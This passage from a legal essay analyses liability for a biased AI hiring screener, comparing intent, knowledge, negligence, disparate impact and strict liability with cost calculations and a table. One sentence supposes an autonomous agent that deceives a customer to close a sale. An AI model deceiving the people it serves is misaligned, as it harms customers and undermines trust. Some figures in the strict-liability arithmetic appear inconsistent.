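Campbell and Smith (2022) oppose this argument in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. They think direct discrimination occurs only when the discriminator regards the trait as a reason for treating someone worse. Nobody at the employer or the vendor regarded sex that way, so on their account the screener's disparity would be indirect discrimination, which an employer can try to justify. Direct sex discrimination generally can't be justified, so if the disparity counted as direct,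 an employer that didn't know its model had learned old prejudices would have almost no defence. That seems harsh if the law attaches the same stigma and penalties as it does to deliberate exclusion, but acceptable if the main consequence is that the employer compensates the women and replaces the model.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin observe that if liability depends on intention and programs have none, companies could escape liability by using programs. The law has faced similar problems with corporations and with people, whose thoughts nobody can read. It has sometimes ascribed an intention to them and sometimes measured their conduct against what a reasonable person would do. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts use both methods as a general rule for AI.

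Where a law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, courts using the reasonableness method would decide AI cases by asking whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If a chatbot invented a criminal record for someone, a court would treat the chatbot as a possibly defective product, because the court can't ask whether the chatbot was malicious. It would ask whether the makers tested the chatbot, filtered harmful output and fixed problems as they appeared. Each company involved would have duties that matched its role.

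A negligence standard works well for the screener. A vendor that sells hiring software could easily have compared pass rates by sex, and an employer that had the pass rates could have asked about them. If the $2 million judgment reflects what the women lost, the expected loss from not testing is 0.4 × $2,000,000 = $800,000, while testing and fixing the screener would cost $130,000, so a careful company would test. A plaintiff would have to prove only that the companies failed to take such precautions, and a vendor that had tested thoroughly and missed something would not be liable.

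Ascribing intention works less well. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Helen Feeney asked the Supreme Court to presume much the same about the Massachusetts legislature, and the Court refused. If courts adopted the presumption only for software, an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination if its model marked down career breaks, but not if its clerk did. Ayres and Balkin rightly say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program, but it doesn't follow that the duty should be higher.

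Proponents of presuming that a program intends its foreseeable effects would answer that the usual reasons for an intent requirement don't apply to programs, which have no freedom to lose and can't be frightened into silence. But they also insist that the people behind a program are really responsible. Those people can be frightened, and they may drop a useful product for fear of a jury. The presumption would also treat every foreseeable disparity as intentional, and so expose an employer to punitive damages for what may have been carelessness. A reasonableness standard avoids this because it judges people openly by their own conduct.

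Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the programs that existed in 2024. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which autonomous agents stuck to goals and developed strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. These factors could matter for an agent that deceives a customer to close a sale, but they would matter little for the screener, which adds up a score and has no strategy.

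### A duty to test, and liability for known harm

A legislature that doesn't want to rely on juries' views of reasonable care could require testing. New York City's audit law does so, but it lets an employer publish an impact ratio of 0.67 and keep using the model. Under the assumptions above, such a law costs the employer $50,000 and benefits the women only if the published figure helps them sue.

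A company could instead be liable for any unjustified disparity that it knew about and did not correct. This is easier to prove than purpose, because a plaintiff could rely on the HR analyst's pass rates and would not need to show why the employer ignored them. It also fits most people's sense of blame, since a company that knowingly keeps using an unfair model has done something wrong even if it did not want the result. But by itself, this is the knowledge rule from the calculation, and a cautious lawyer would tell the analyst to stop calculating pass rates so that the company would not learn of a disparity.

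The two rules work better together. If a company must test, it can't protect itself by staying ignorant, and if it must act on what it finds, the test has a purpose. The combination still depends on the penalty for not testing. If inspectors catch one company in ten that skips the test, the penalty has to exceed

130,000 ÷ 0.1 = $1.3 million

before testing is cheaper. New York's fines are nowhere near that, unless the violations number in the hundreds or more.

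The table gives the employer's expected cost under each rule, assuming that a plaintiff has a 0.2 chance of winning if she must prove negligence, 0.3 under an impact rule that allows a business necessity defence, and 0.4 under strict liability.

| Rule | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose required | $0 | $50,000 | Don't test |
| Knowledge required | $0 | $130,000 | Don't test |
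| Knowledge, with ignorance treated as willful half the time | $120,000 | $130,000 | Don't test |
| Negligence | $160,000 | $130,000 | Test, and fix any disparity |
| Impact | $240,000 | $130,000 | Test, and fix any disparity |
| Strict liability | $320,000 | $130,000 | Test, and fix any disparity |
| Duty to test, with liability for known harm | Penalty × chance of being caught | $130,000 | Depends on the penalty |

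### Strict liability

Negligence, impact and strict liability all lead this employer to test. They differ in who pays when a careful company still causes harm. Suppose the test misses one disparity in five. The employer pays $50,000 for the test and, on average, 0.4 × 0.8 × 200,000 = $64,000 for fixes. The disparities that the test missed would lead to judgments averaging

0.4 × 0.2 × 600,000 = $48,000

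at the 0.3 chance of a judgment. Under a negligence rule the employer doesn't pay that amount, because it took reasonable care, and the rejected women bear the loss. Under strict liability the employer pays. That seems fair when the disparity has no justification, since the employer chose the tool and got the benefit of it.

Strict liability suits AI that injures people better than AI that ranks them, because some disparities in ranking are justified. A hospital that hires only licensed nurses will reject more people from any group in which fewer applicants have a license. It has not wronged them, and making it pay damages would push it to drop the requirement or hire by quota. When a robot kills a worker, as one killed Wanda Holbrook, a court does not need to ask whether the death served a business purpose. For hiring, a disparate impact rule with a real business necessity defence keeps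 most of the incentive for employers to test their models without charging them for legitimate requirements.

Intent can still affect remedies even if liability doesn't depend on it. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employment tribunal that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies, such as recommending that the employer change its practice, before it awards damages. A similar rule for the screener could lead to an order to replace the model, with larger awards against an employer that knew about the disparity and did nothing.
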